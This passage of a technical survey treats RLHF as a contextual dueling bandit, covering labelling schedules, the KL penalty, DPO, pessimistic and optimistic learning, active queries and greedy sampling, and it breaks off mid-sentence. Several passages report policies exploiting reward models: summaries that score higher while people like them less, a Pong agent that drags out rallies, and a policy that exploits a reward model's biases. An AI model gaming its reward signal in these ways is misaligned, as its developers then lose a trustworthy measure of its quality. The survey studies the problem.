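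The researchers told raters to penalise inaccuracy in the summaries but did not mention copying, and a summary that copies its source is quick to check. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts. The researchers concluded that raters had judged a different kind of quality from the one the researchers wanted, and that the online setting had made this harder to catch.

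They recommended a middle course, in which the developer collects a batch of raters' answers, fits the reward model, trains the policy with the reward model frozen, and then collects another batch on the new policy's responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) adopted this approach and called it offline, although later batches included responses from newly trained policies. The slower schedule gave the researchers time to train raters, answer their questions in a chat room and check their work. On one set of summaries, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

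Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models on roughly 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons. They had no systematic plan for which policies' summaries to send to raters, and chose what seemed best at the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, which are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together. Most of the responses came from models trained only to imitate human demonstrations, and some came from models also trained with human feedback.

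Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week during the last phase of collection. Each time, they trained a new reward model on all the data, then trained a new policy against it. Training against a reward model tends to narrow a policy's range of responses, so they gave raters several versions at once to keep the data varied. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open-weight chat models, describes a similar weekly schedule on a much larger scale.

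| Project | Raters | Human answers | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Scale AI | 5,000 for style, up to 60,000 for summaries | Continuous |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | 64,832 comparisons | Large batches |
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors, from Upwork and Scale AI | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Mostly before reinforcement learning |
| Bai and colleagues | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | About 162,000 comparisons | Roughly weekly for five weeks, after two earlier rounds |
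| *Llama 2* | Annotators following Meta's guidelines | About 1.4 million comparisons | 14 weekly batches, five successive chat models |

A large dataset can still come mostly from a few people. At an early stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 workers had produced around 80% of the data.

Updating a language model takes a lot of computation, which also favours batches. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) assumes large batches and infrequent policy updates for this reason. The labs mostly adapted by drawing new responses from a better model, whereas the batched learners described earlier used past answers to pick each new comparison.

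### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

During training, these projects subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting point, known as the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few responses and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

For a single prompt, let ρ(a) be the reference policy's probability of giving response a, π(a) the new policy's probability, and r(a) the reward. The KL-regularised objective is to choose π to maximise

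J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − (1/η) Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from ρ, which is 0 when the two are the same and grows as π favours responses that are unlikely under ρ. A larger η gives more weight to reward. Most papers on language models write β for 1/η.

To find the best policy, define

π\*(a) = ρ(a) e^(η r(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(a) e^(η r(a)).

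Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(a) = (1/η) [ln(π\*(a)/ρ(a)) + ln Z].

If we put this into J, the terms in ρ cancel, leaving

J(π) = (1/η) [ln Z − Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π\*(a))].

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π\*. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. It multiplies each reference probability by e^(η × reward) and rescales the results.

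Suppose there are three possible responses and η is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × e^reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 1.02. The penalty is 0.34, so the objective is 0.68. Always giving the best response, C, would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of ln 10, or 2.30. The objective would then be −0.30, which is worse than leaving the policy unchanged. If η were 3, C would have a probability of 0.90.

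The best policy here is random, unlike in an ordinary bandit problem, so it keeps producing varied responses even when the learner treats its reward estimates as correct. But it can never give a response that has zero probability under the reference policy, and a response that is extremely rare under that policy needs a very high reward to become common.

In practice, training may stop well short of this solution. Ziegler and colleagues tested a known reward function, which let them estimate the optimum, and found a significant gap after 2 million responses. Longer training closed most of the gap. The penalty can also be too small to matter. Bai and colleagues set 1/η to 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

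### Direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It fits the KL-regularised policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model. The method starts from the expression for r(a) above. For two responses to the same prompt, ln Z is the same and drops out of the difference between their rewards. Substituting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

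P(rater prefers a to b) = σ((1/η) [ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) − ln(π(b)/ρ(b))]),

where σ again turns a reward gap into a Bradley–Terry probability. Everything inside the brackets is a probability that a language model can calculate. The developer adjusts π until the formula predicts the raters' answers as well as possible, which is an ordinary fitting problem with no reinforcement learning stage.

In the example, the new policy multiplies the probability of C by 3.73 and that of B by 1.37. The logarithms of these factors differ by 1, which is also the difference between the two rewards, so the formula predicts that raters prefer C to B 73% of the time. If they chose C more often than that, DPO would raise C's probability relative to B's.

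Like a separate reward model, DPO depends on the Bradley–Terry model, and it can overfit sparse data. Developers often collect only one judgment per pair of responses. If that judgment were the only data, the best fit would be a predicted preference of 100%, which would require an infinite difference in reward. Only the other comparisons, or stopping training early, keep the policy from moving too far in that direction.

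The fixed set of comparisons also limits what DPO can learn, since nobody has judged the responses that the new policy produces. Developers can address this by collecting new comparisons and training again. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected new preferences in each round, fitted its reward model to all the preference data so far, and used only the latest batches for DPO.

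### Why reward models misjudge new responses

A reward model learns from responses that earlier policies produced. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that the first policy's responses mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model has little evidence about what distinguishes very good ones. Training then moves the policy towards responses with high predicted rewards, where the predictions are least reliable.

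Training a policy to get high scores makes the problem worse. Even if the reward model overrates some responses and underrates others by equal amounts, the policy will tend to find the overrated ones. UCB1 would correct such an error by playing the arm and observing a real reward, but a policy trained against a frozen reward model gets the same inflated score every time, so the error lasts until raters see the new responses.

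Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to different degrees against one reward model and asked raters to compare the summaries with human-written ones. With more training, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model's predicted preference for them kept rising. Eventually, its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they collected all their comparisons at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

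Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other. This test may understate how much that model overrated the policy, because both models learned from the same kind of data and could make the same errors.

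New comparisons of the latest policy's responses, known as on-policy data, fill this gap, but they are harder to judge. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on responses from the initial model, 70% on the best of several sampled responses, and 67% on responses from the weekly updated policies. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 85% for the best raters on the easiest comparisons to about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same trained policy.

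Meta found that the share of near ties rose as its models improved. Its helpfulness reward model matched the raters' choice in 81% of pairs where they had called one response significantly better, but in only 55% where they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. The model's accuracy was still improving with more data after more than a million comparisons.

Pairs on which raters disagree make poor training data on their own. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons from the summarisation project that differed in how much raters agreed. The model trained only on the pairs with the least agreement learned the slowest. The most accurate model was trained on a set with the same spread of agreement as the full data, and it outperformed the model trained on the set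 with the most agreement.

For Llama 3, Meta later dealt with near ties in two ways. It made prompts more complex as the model improved, concentrating on areas where the model lagged. For some prompts, it also collected an edited version of the preferred response, which ranked above both originals. These edits gave the reward model examples better than the policy's own output.

Some developers now use a reward model instead of people to answer the queries. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, an existing reward model scored 16 responses per prompt. Offline DPO on a fixed set of these judgements raised performance about 0.6 above the baseline. Online DPO, which used the same reward model to score new responses as the policy changed, stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases. New responses do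 not correct a reward model's errors if the same model judges them.

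## Analysing language-model training as a contextual dueling bandit, 2021–2024

Developers decided largely by judgement how many comparisons to collect and whose responses to show. Between 2021 and 2024, theorists treated learning from these comparisons as a contextual dueling bandit and studied how many a learner should need if it chooses them well. Much of their work depends on a measure of how little information past comparisons provide about a new pair of responses. A learner that can request more comparisons should look for pairs for which this measure is large, while a learner with a fixed set of labels should discount responses about which those labels provide little information.

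### Policies as arms

*Contextual Dueling Bandits*, the first analysis of dueling bandits with contexts, was motivated by web search. It treats each policy as an arm. In a duel, two policies each pick an action for a randomly drawn context, and a user prefers one of the actions. The preferences need not fit any ranking, because the goal is a von Neumann winner, which here is a random mix of policies.

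One of its algorithms runs two copies of Exp4.P, an algorithm for ordinary contextual bandits, against each other, as in Sparring. With K actions and N policies, its regret after T rounds is at most of order √(KT ln(N/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ. Increasing N from a million to a trillion doubles ln N and so raises the bound by only about 40%, but computing time and memory grow in proportion to N.

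Two other algorithms avoid that problem by first comparing random pairs and then calculating an approximate winner. With ten actions and a million policies, they need on the order of 140,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors, to find a mix of policies that wins at least 45% of its duels against any policy. According to the paper, companies often prefer random pairs to chosen ones because their systems cannot feed results back into the choice of queries. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of actions, which makes this approach impractical for a language model with its vast number of possible responses.

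### Rewards built from features

In *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, Saha (2021) removed the dependence on K by assuming that a response's reward is a weighted sum of d numbers, called features, that describe the response in its context. The weights θ are unknown but the same for every context. If z is the first response's features minus the second's, raters prefer the first with probability σ(θ·z), where σ is again the Bradley–Terry curve.

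The learner also needs to know how well its data cover a given difference z. Let V be the sum of zzᵀ over all past comparisons, and

w(z) = √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z).

If two responses differ by 1 in a single feature, and the only past comparisons involving that feature were n pairs that also differed by 1 in it and in nothing else, then w is 1/√n. It is large for differences that raters have seldom judged. Saha's simpler algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair, uses it as follows:

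1. Compare some random pairs, until they cover every feature.
2. Estimate θ by logistic regression on all comparisons so far.
3. For the next context, keep each response that could still be the best. Its estimated lead over every other response, plus c times w for that pair, must be above zero. The constant c sets the level of confidence.
4. Among these responses, compare the two with the largest w.
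5. Record the answer and return to step 2.

Step 3 limits regret by excluding responses that are probably worse, and step 4 makes the comparison informative. Saha points out that an ordinary bandit algorithm would fail here if it treated each pair as one arm and a win for the first response as the reward. It would learn to compare the best response with the worst, because that pair has the highest win rate.

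Saha counts regret as the average shortfall of the two responses from the best one, and proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, it is at most of order

(1/κ) · d√T · ln(T/(dδ)),

plus the cost of the initial random comparisons. Here κ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the reward gaps that can occur, so 1/κ grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The number of responses does not appear. A more elaborate algorithm, which eliminates responses in stages, improves the order to √(dT), apart from logarithmic factors. Saha also shows that no algorithm can guarantee a better order.

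The difference is large when there are many features. If the features come from inside a language model, 4,096 is a plausible value for d. At that value, ignoring κ, constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 1.7 billion comparisons with the simpler algorithm and about 410,000 with the elaborate one. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 lie between the two. These are worst-case figures, and the simpler algorithm often did better than the elaborate one in Saha's experiments.

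Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, allow curves other than Bradley–Terry, provided the correct curve is known. Their algorithm, CoLSTIM, imitates a rater by adding random noise to each response's estimated reward, with more noise where the estimate is less certain. It picks the response with the highest total, then the challenger with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating that response. The regret is again of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors, if the chosen pairs keep covering every feature.

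They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee that weak regret, which counts only the better of the two responses, grows more slowly than this. Winner Stays could keep its total weak regret below a fixed limit, but that result was for a fixed set of arms with fixed leads. New contexts can keep giving the learner choices it has not yet settled.

Real rewards are unlikely to be a weighted sum of known features, so Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, estimate the reward with a neural network. Their learner picks the response with the highest estimate and compares it with an optimistic choice, which favours responses unlike the first. Their proof requires a very wide network, with width growing as a power of the number of rounds, and they tested the method only on synthetic data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General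 Function Approximation*, also pair a greedy choice with an optimistic one. Their analysis covers any class of reward functions that contains the true one, and removes from the main term of the regret bound a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

### Whether comparisons cost more than scores

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that learning from comparisons need not be much harder than learning from scores, even though a comparison seems to carry less information. For a wide range of preference models, existing algorithms that learn from rewards can learn from preferences with little or no loss of efficiency.

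When preferences come from a hidden reward, Wang and colleagues turn the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning with small errors in the rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why this is possible. If a response wins 73% of its comparisons with some fixed response, its reward is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A learner with enough comparisons can therefore calculate approximate rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect its decisions. When preferences follow no order, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner instead, using algorithms that find the equilibrium of a two-player game.

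The analysis of Interleaved Filter had already shown that comparisons raise regret by only a constant factor when preferences follow a strict order. Both results are stated in terms of the number of answers and don't account for the effort each answer takes.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Developers often have a fixed set of labels and cannot collect more. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this offline case, again assuming a reward linear in known features. Developers usually fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the raters' answers most probable. Zhu and colleagues proved that the estimated weights approach the true ones for feature differences that the data cover. But a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward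 can still perform badly. In a four-action problem they constructed, this policy's reward falls short of the best policy's by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A chatbot can answer a question plainly or add an example, a joke, or both. Each addition has a weight, and an answer's reward is the sum of the weights of its additions. Raters have compared the plain answer with the other versions as follows.

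| Answer | Comparisons with the plain answer | Estimated reward | w | Estimate minus 4w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With an example | Won 248 of 400 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| With a joke | Won 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| With both | None | 1.59 | 0.50 | −0.42 |

The answer with both an example and a joke has the highest estimated reward, although nobody has judged it. Most of that estimate rests on four comparisons involving a joke. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 for an example and −0.4 for a joke. The joke would still have an 18% chance of winning at least three of the four comparisons, and the chatbot would then give an answer that loses to the example alone 60% of the time. Another 4,000 comparisons between the plain answer and the example would not correct the mistake.

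The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is pessimism. The learner judges each response by the low end of its plausible reward,

estimated reward − c · w(x − v),

where x stands for the response's features and v for those of a reference response, here the plain answer. The reference is needed because comparisons reveal only differences. They suggest using the features that are most common in the data. The last column of the table sets c to 4, which is about two standard errors when raters are nearly evenly split. The pessimistic learner chooses the answer with an example, which is the best one under the true weights.

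With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most

C √(d + ln(1/δ)) · w(x\* − v),

where x\* is the average of the features of the best policy's responses and C depends on the range of rewards. The last factor measures coverage, which is good when w is small. In the example, w is 0.05 if the best answer is the one with an example and 0.50 if it is the one with both. The guarantee is ten times looser in the second case, and tightening it to match would take 100 times as many comparisons in the same proportions.

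The data do not have to cover bad responses, because pessimism keeps the learner away from responses on which it has little data. The same bound holds when any other policy replaces the best one as the point of comparison. The learner therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, but it may miss a better policy that the data cover poorly.

Calculating w this way requires a linear reward, so developers cannot apply the method directly to a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a substitute, because it keeps the model's responses close to those in the data.

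They also studied the rankings that OpenAI's raters gave for InstructGPT. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did, leads to the right weights as data accumulate, but fitting a model of the whole ranking is more accurate for large datasets. Adding more options helps less if raters only name a winner. Saha proved that the lowest possible regret is of order √(dT) whether raters pick the better of two responses or the best of any larger number.

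### Seeking out what the data lack

If the chatbot's developer can ask raters another question, Saha's algorithm selects a useful one. With c again at 4, it rules out the plain answer and the one with only a joke, because adding an example clearly improves each of them. Raters then compare the answer that has only an example with the one that has an example and a joke, so the result depends only on the joke.

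In these analyses, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward. In practice, RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which makes the best policy randomised. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds this penalty to the contextual bandit. It uses pessimism when the dataset is fixed and optimism when the learner can collect new labels, and it also covers a hybrid of the two settings. Practical versions of its algorithms outperformed DPO and RSO, another method of training on preferences, at aligning real language models.

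Collecting new labels does not by itself ensure that the learner explores. In online DPO, the current policy produces both responses to each prompt, a rater compares them, and DPO then updates the policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration, because new kinds of response appear only by chance. They proved that it can fail with just two possible responses. For any η above about 5.5, there is a reference policy with which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best KL-regularised objective for up to

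½ e^(η/8)

rounds, with a probability that does not shrink as η grows. This is about 134,000 rounds when η is 100 and 36 billion when it is 200. The reason is that the reference policy makes the better response so rare that the model may never produce it. The result therefore does not apply to a model that already gives good answers fairly often.

Their algorithm, XPO, changes online DPO in two ways. It draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, and it adds a term to the loss. After each answer, it chooses the policy π that minimises

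α Σ ln π(bᵢ) − Σ ln σ((1/η) [ln(π(aᵢ⁺)/ρ(aᵢ⁺)) − ln(π(aᵢ⁻)/ρ(aᵢ⁻))]).

Here bᵢ is the response drawn from the reference policy ρ in round i, aᵢ⁺ is the response the rater preferred and aᵢ⁻ is the one the rater rejected. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first sum, weighted by α, lowers the probability of responses the reference policy already produces, which leaves more probability for others.

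This amounts to optimism because of how the best KL-regularised policy relates to rewards. As shown earlier, that policy satisfies

(1/η) ln Z = r(a) − (1/η) ln(π\*(a)/ρ(a)),

and (1/η) ln Z is the highest value that the objective can reach. For a given reward r(a), a lower probability π\*(a) implies a higher attainable value, because there must be better responses elsewhere. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, the extra term therefore favours the one that promises the most.

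In the earlier example with η = 1, the reference policy gave responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose raters have compared only A and B, and have shown that B's reward is higher by 1. The best policy gives C 7% of the time if C's reward equals A's, and 37% of the time if C's reward is 2 higher than A's. Both policies have the same ratio of A to B, so the DPO loss is the same for both. The extra term favours the second policy because that policy gives A and B less probability. The model then produces C more often, and if raters dislike C, training on their answers lowers its probability again.

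To come within ε of the best objective, XPO needs on the order of

C_cov · ln N / ε²

comparisons, where N is the number of policies under consideration. This omits logarithmic factors and one that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The coverability C_cov describes how well a single, ideally chosen dataset could cover every policy. It is the largest ratio between the probability that any policy gives a response and that response's share of the ideal dataset. With two responses it is at most 2. Guarantees for passive exploration depend instead on the ratio to the reference policy's probability, which reaches 1,000 if that policy gives the best response once in a thousand tries.

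Coverability can still be enormous. If, for each possible response, the policies include one that always gives it, C_cov equals the number of responses. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the policies overlap substantially. It also requires finding the policy with the lowest loss, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as η grows. Their focus is theoretical, but they describe XPO as a one-line change to existing code. The guarantee still holds with larger batches and fewer updates, which suits the way labelling companies work.

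Two other groups published similar additions to DPO in the same week. Another group applied a similar term with the opposite sign to make offline training pessimistic. Some later results do not require optimism at all.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

The learners so far ask for a comparison in every round. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, gave the learner the option of acting without asking. Their algorithm, AURORA, works as follows:

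1. Keep every preference model whose predictions are close to those that the learner made on past queries.
2. For the new context, list the arm that each of these models considers best.
3. If they all name the same arm, play it and do not ask.
4. Otherwise, pick two arms from the list and ask which is better. Pick them uniformly at random at first, then favour arms with higher estimates once the possible regret reaches order √T.

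The bounds depend on the gap Δ, the smallest lead of the best arm over any other arm in any context. They also depend on D, the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of queries in which each answer could still surprise the learner. Apart from logarithmic factors and the difficulty of fitting the preference model,

regret ≤ the smaller of √(KT) and K²D/Δ,

queries ≤ the smaller of T and K³D²/Δ².

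The algorithm does not need Δ as an input. Halving Δ quadruples the second limit on queries. Once the algorithm has resolved every choice, it can run indefinitely with almost no further queries.

Near ties can remove the guaranteed saving in queries. If some contexts have a gap below a chosen threshold, the bound on queries gains a term that grows with the square of their number, so a hundred such contexts in 10,000 rounds can be enough. Sekhari and colleagues also proved that every algorithm with worst-case regret of order √(KT) must make on the order of T queries on some problem.

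The method also extends to tasks with several steps, in which an expert compares two actions by how well things would go if the expert took over afterwards. The learner can outperform the expert because it can choose the better action at each step, even when the expert would not have taken it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removed the factor K³, which is already 1,000 with ten arms, by assuming that the reward is linear in d features. The learner picks one response at random and a second that beats it by the most on an optimistic estimate. If w for the pair is below a threshold, the learner gives the second response without asking for a comparison. Otherwise it draws a response from its current policy, asks for a comparison with the random one, and updates the policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order d²/Δ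 and the number of queries is at most of order d²/Δ², regardless of the number of rounds.

To set the threshold, the learner must know Δ or try several values. For a language model, Δ is likely to be tiny, since many responses to a prompt are nearly as good as the best one. The regret also counts only one of the two responses, on the grounds that a user offered several responses will choose the best.

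Ji and colleagues then tested a practical version, ADPO, on a language model with seven billion parameters. ADPO cannot calculate w, so it uses the gap between the two rewards implied by the model's own probabilities. It queries the label when the gap is small and otherwise trains the model on its own prediction of the label. Each query looked up a label in an existing dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. Scores are out of 100, and the average covers six standard tests.

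| Training | Labels used | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8k (mathematics) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 | 60.10 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 | 60.23 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 | 60.22 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 | 58.89 |

ADPO had the highest average with about half the labels, but this is weak evidence that choosing queries saves labels. Ordinary DPO lost only 0.06 points when training stopped after 35,700 labels, so the remaining labels improved its results on these tests very little. ADPO's lead comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five tests together, ADPO averaged 0.31 points below full DPO. None of the six tests involves asking people which response they prefer.

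The gain comes from the model's own labels. When Ji and colleagues left out the pairs the model was confident about instead of labelling them automatically, the average score fell to between 58.44 and 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly worse than ordinary DPO with fewer labels. Relying too heavily on automatic labels also did harm. With only 16,000 real labels, the mathematics score dropped to 20.39, well below its level before preference training.

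The practical rule also differs from the theoretical one because it relies on the predicted gap instead of w. A small w means that past comparisons already cover the pair, while a large predicted gap means only that the model is confident. A model that is confidently wrong will therefore train on its own mistake. The rule will also send raters pairs they have already shown to be ties, which is the weakness of uncertainty sampling. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not cover ADPO.

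### What the proofs assume of raters

All of these bounds count answers from an idealised rater. Most of them rely on the following assumptions:

- One fixed reward. Every answer reflects the same hidden reward function, whoever gives it and whenever. Sekhari and colleagues need only a fixed preference function in which a beats c whenever a beats b and b beats c. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* allows preferences to change from round to round, even if an adversary chooses them, but its regret bound for that case grows with the number of actions.
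- A reward that the learner can represent. The true reward must be linear in the chosen features or belong to the class of functions that the learner considers. If raters care about something that the features leave out, more labels will not reveal it.
- Independent noise. Otherwise w is misleading, because it shrinks with every answer, including a repeated answer from the same person.
- A known link between rewards and choices. This is usually the Bradley–Terry curve. Bengs and colleagues allow alternatives, such as normally distributed noise, but the learner must know the right curve in advance.
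- Answers before the next choice. Most of the online algorithms update after every comparison.

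## Whether the learner must explore on purpose, 2024–2026

The online algorithms that theorists analysed up to 2024 mostly explore on purpose, by favouring responses they have little data on. For a language model, this requires calculating a bonus for uncertainty or searching a set of plausible reward functions, both of which are hard at scale. Later work shows that the KL penalty in RLHF can provide some of this exploration, because it keeps the policy random. Whether this randomness is enough depends on how strong the penalty is and how often the reference policy already gives good responses.

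### Why small errors cost little under a KL penalty

As shown earlier, a policy π falls short of the best KL-regularised policy π\* by

(1/η) Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π\*(a)).

When a learner's reward estimates are slightly wrong and it adopts the policy that would be best if they were right, its loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. In the example with three responses and η = 1, overestimating C's reward by 0.1 leads to a loss of 0.0012, and overestimating it by 0.2 leads to a loss of 0.0048. In an ordinary bandit problem, an error that makes the wrong arm look best leads to a loss equal to the full difference between the two arms' expected rewards.

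After t answers, a reward estimate is typically wrong by an amount of order 1/√t. The total loss over T rounds grows as √T if each round's loss is proportional to the error, but only as ln T if it is proportional to the squared error, because round t then contributes an amount of order 1/t.

Heyang Zhao and colleagues used this property in 2024 to show that a learner with good data coverage needs on the order of 1/ε labels, instead of 1/ε², to come within ε of the best regularised policy. Their 2025 algorithm, KL-UCB, raises each estimated reward by a margin for uncertainty, as UCB1 does, then samples from the policy that would be best under the raised estimates. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, give KL-UCB's regret as order η D ln N ln T, where D is the eluder dimension and N is the number of reward functions under consideration.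 Unlike UCB1's logarithmic bound, this bound stays useful when two arms are nearly tied.

The fast rate requires a strong enough penalty. For K separate arms with numerical rewards, Ji and colleagues prove that regret grows about as ηK times a power of ln T when η is below √(T/K), and as √(KT) when η is above it. With ten arms and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is η = 100.

Regret also has a narrower meaning here, because it is measured against the best regularised policy. In the three-response example, that policy earns an average reward of 1.02, while the best response has a reward of 2, and the difference of 0.98 per round does not count as regret. Ji and colleagues therefore warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret of this kind may not have the best possible ordinary regret.

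### Greedy sampling

KL-UCB still explores on purpose. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that a learner can drop the margin for uncertainty and keep the logarithmic rate. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For a new prompt, draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask a rater which is better.
3. Fit a reward function to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
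4. Adopt the policy that would be best if this reward function were exactly right, and return to step 1.

The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every policy that step 4 can produce gives response a the probability ρ(a)e^(η r(a))/Z, where ρ is the reference policy. The factor e^(η r(a)) lies between 1 and e^η, and so does Z, which is an average of such factors. Therefore

e^(−η) ≤ π(a)/ρ(a) ≤ e^η.

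With η = 1, a response that the reference policy gives 10% of the time still has a probability of at least 3.7%, however badly the learner misjudges it. The learner therefore keeps receiving labels for it and can correct the mistake, unlike a greedy learner in an ordinary bandit problem.

This ratio also lets the proof relate the learner's errors under one policy to the data it collected under another. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret under the Bradley–Terry model is at most

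4η e^(2η+1) · D · ln(NT/δ).

The theorem in the main text has e^η, but the proof gives e^(2η). This regret counts only the current policy's response, so showing raters the reference policy's responses does not add to it.

Wu and colleagues proved a similar result for preferences that need not fit any ranking. The target is then a regularised form of the von Neumann winner, whose probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by e^(η × win rate) and rescaled. Win rates also lie between 0 and 1, so the same limits on the ratio apply. An earlier analysis based on optimism implied regret of order √T. The new bound is logarithmic in T, but its constant contains a term with e^(9η).

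Greedy learning also works offline if the data cover everything the reference policy produces. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' four-action problem, in which more labels did not save a greedy learner. But their objective had no KL penalty, and their data hardly covered some of the actions. When both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy, the number of labels that Wu and colleagues guarantee to be enough under the Bradley–Terry model is

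6η e^(2η+1) ln(N/δ) / ε.

The last column below applies this formula to a million candidate reward functions, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence.

| η | e^η | e^(2η) | Labels guaranteed to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 55 | 3 million |
| 5 | 148 | 22,000 | 3 billion |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million | 130 trillion |

The guarantee is therefore useful only under a strong penalty. If rewards span a range R instead of 1, ηR replaces η. Bai and colleagues' penalty corresponds to η = 1,000, so even with a reward range of 1, e^η has 435 digits.

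In simulations with six possible responses and η = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods. With so few responses, the simulations hardly test whether greedy sampling can find a rare one.

### Responses the reference policy almost never gives

Suppose that, for one prompt, the best response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference policy produces the best one once in a million tries. If η is 1, the best regularised policy produces it fewer than three times in a million, and a learner that never finds it loses less than two millionths per round. If η is 20, the best regularised policy produces it 99.8% of the time, and a learner loses 0.31 per round until it finds that response. A learner that stays close to the reference policy would need about 500,000 comparisons on average to encounter it.

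A strong penalty thus removes the need for exploration partly by making rare responses not worth finding. Greedy sampling can have logarithmic regret even though Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO, which is also greedy, can fail for ½e^(η/8) rounds, because regret that grows slowly with the number of rounds can still be very large when η is large. Drawing one response from the reference policy does not help if that policy almost never produces the best one.

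Wu and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the exponential factors in their bounds are fundamental. Xie and colleagues' result suggests that greedy methods cannot avoid them altogether, although the exponent could be much smaller than 2η. Comparisons on other prompts might show that a rare response is good before anyone has seen it, but a guarantee that holds for every problem cannot rely on this.

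Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, improved the greedy bound by removing the eluder dimension D, which can be very large for flexible reward models. For numerical rewards, the regret is of order

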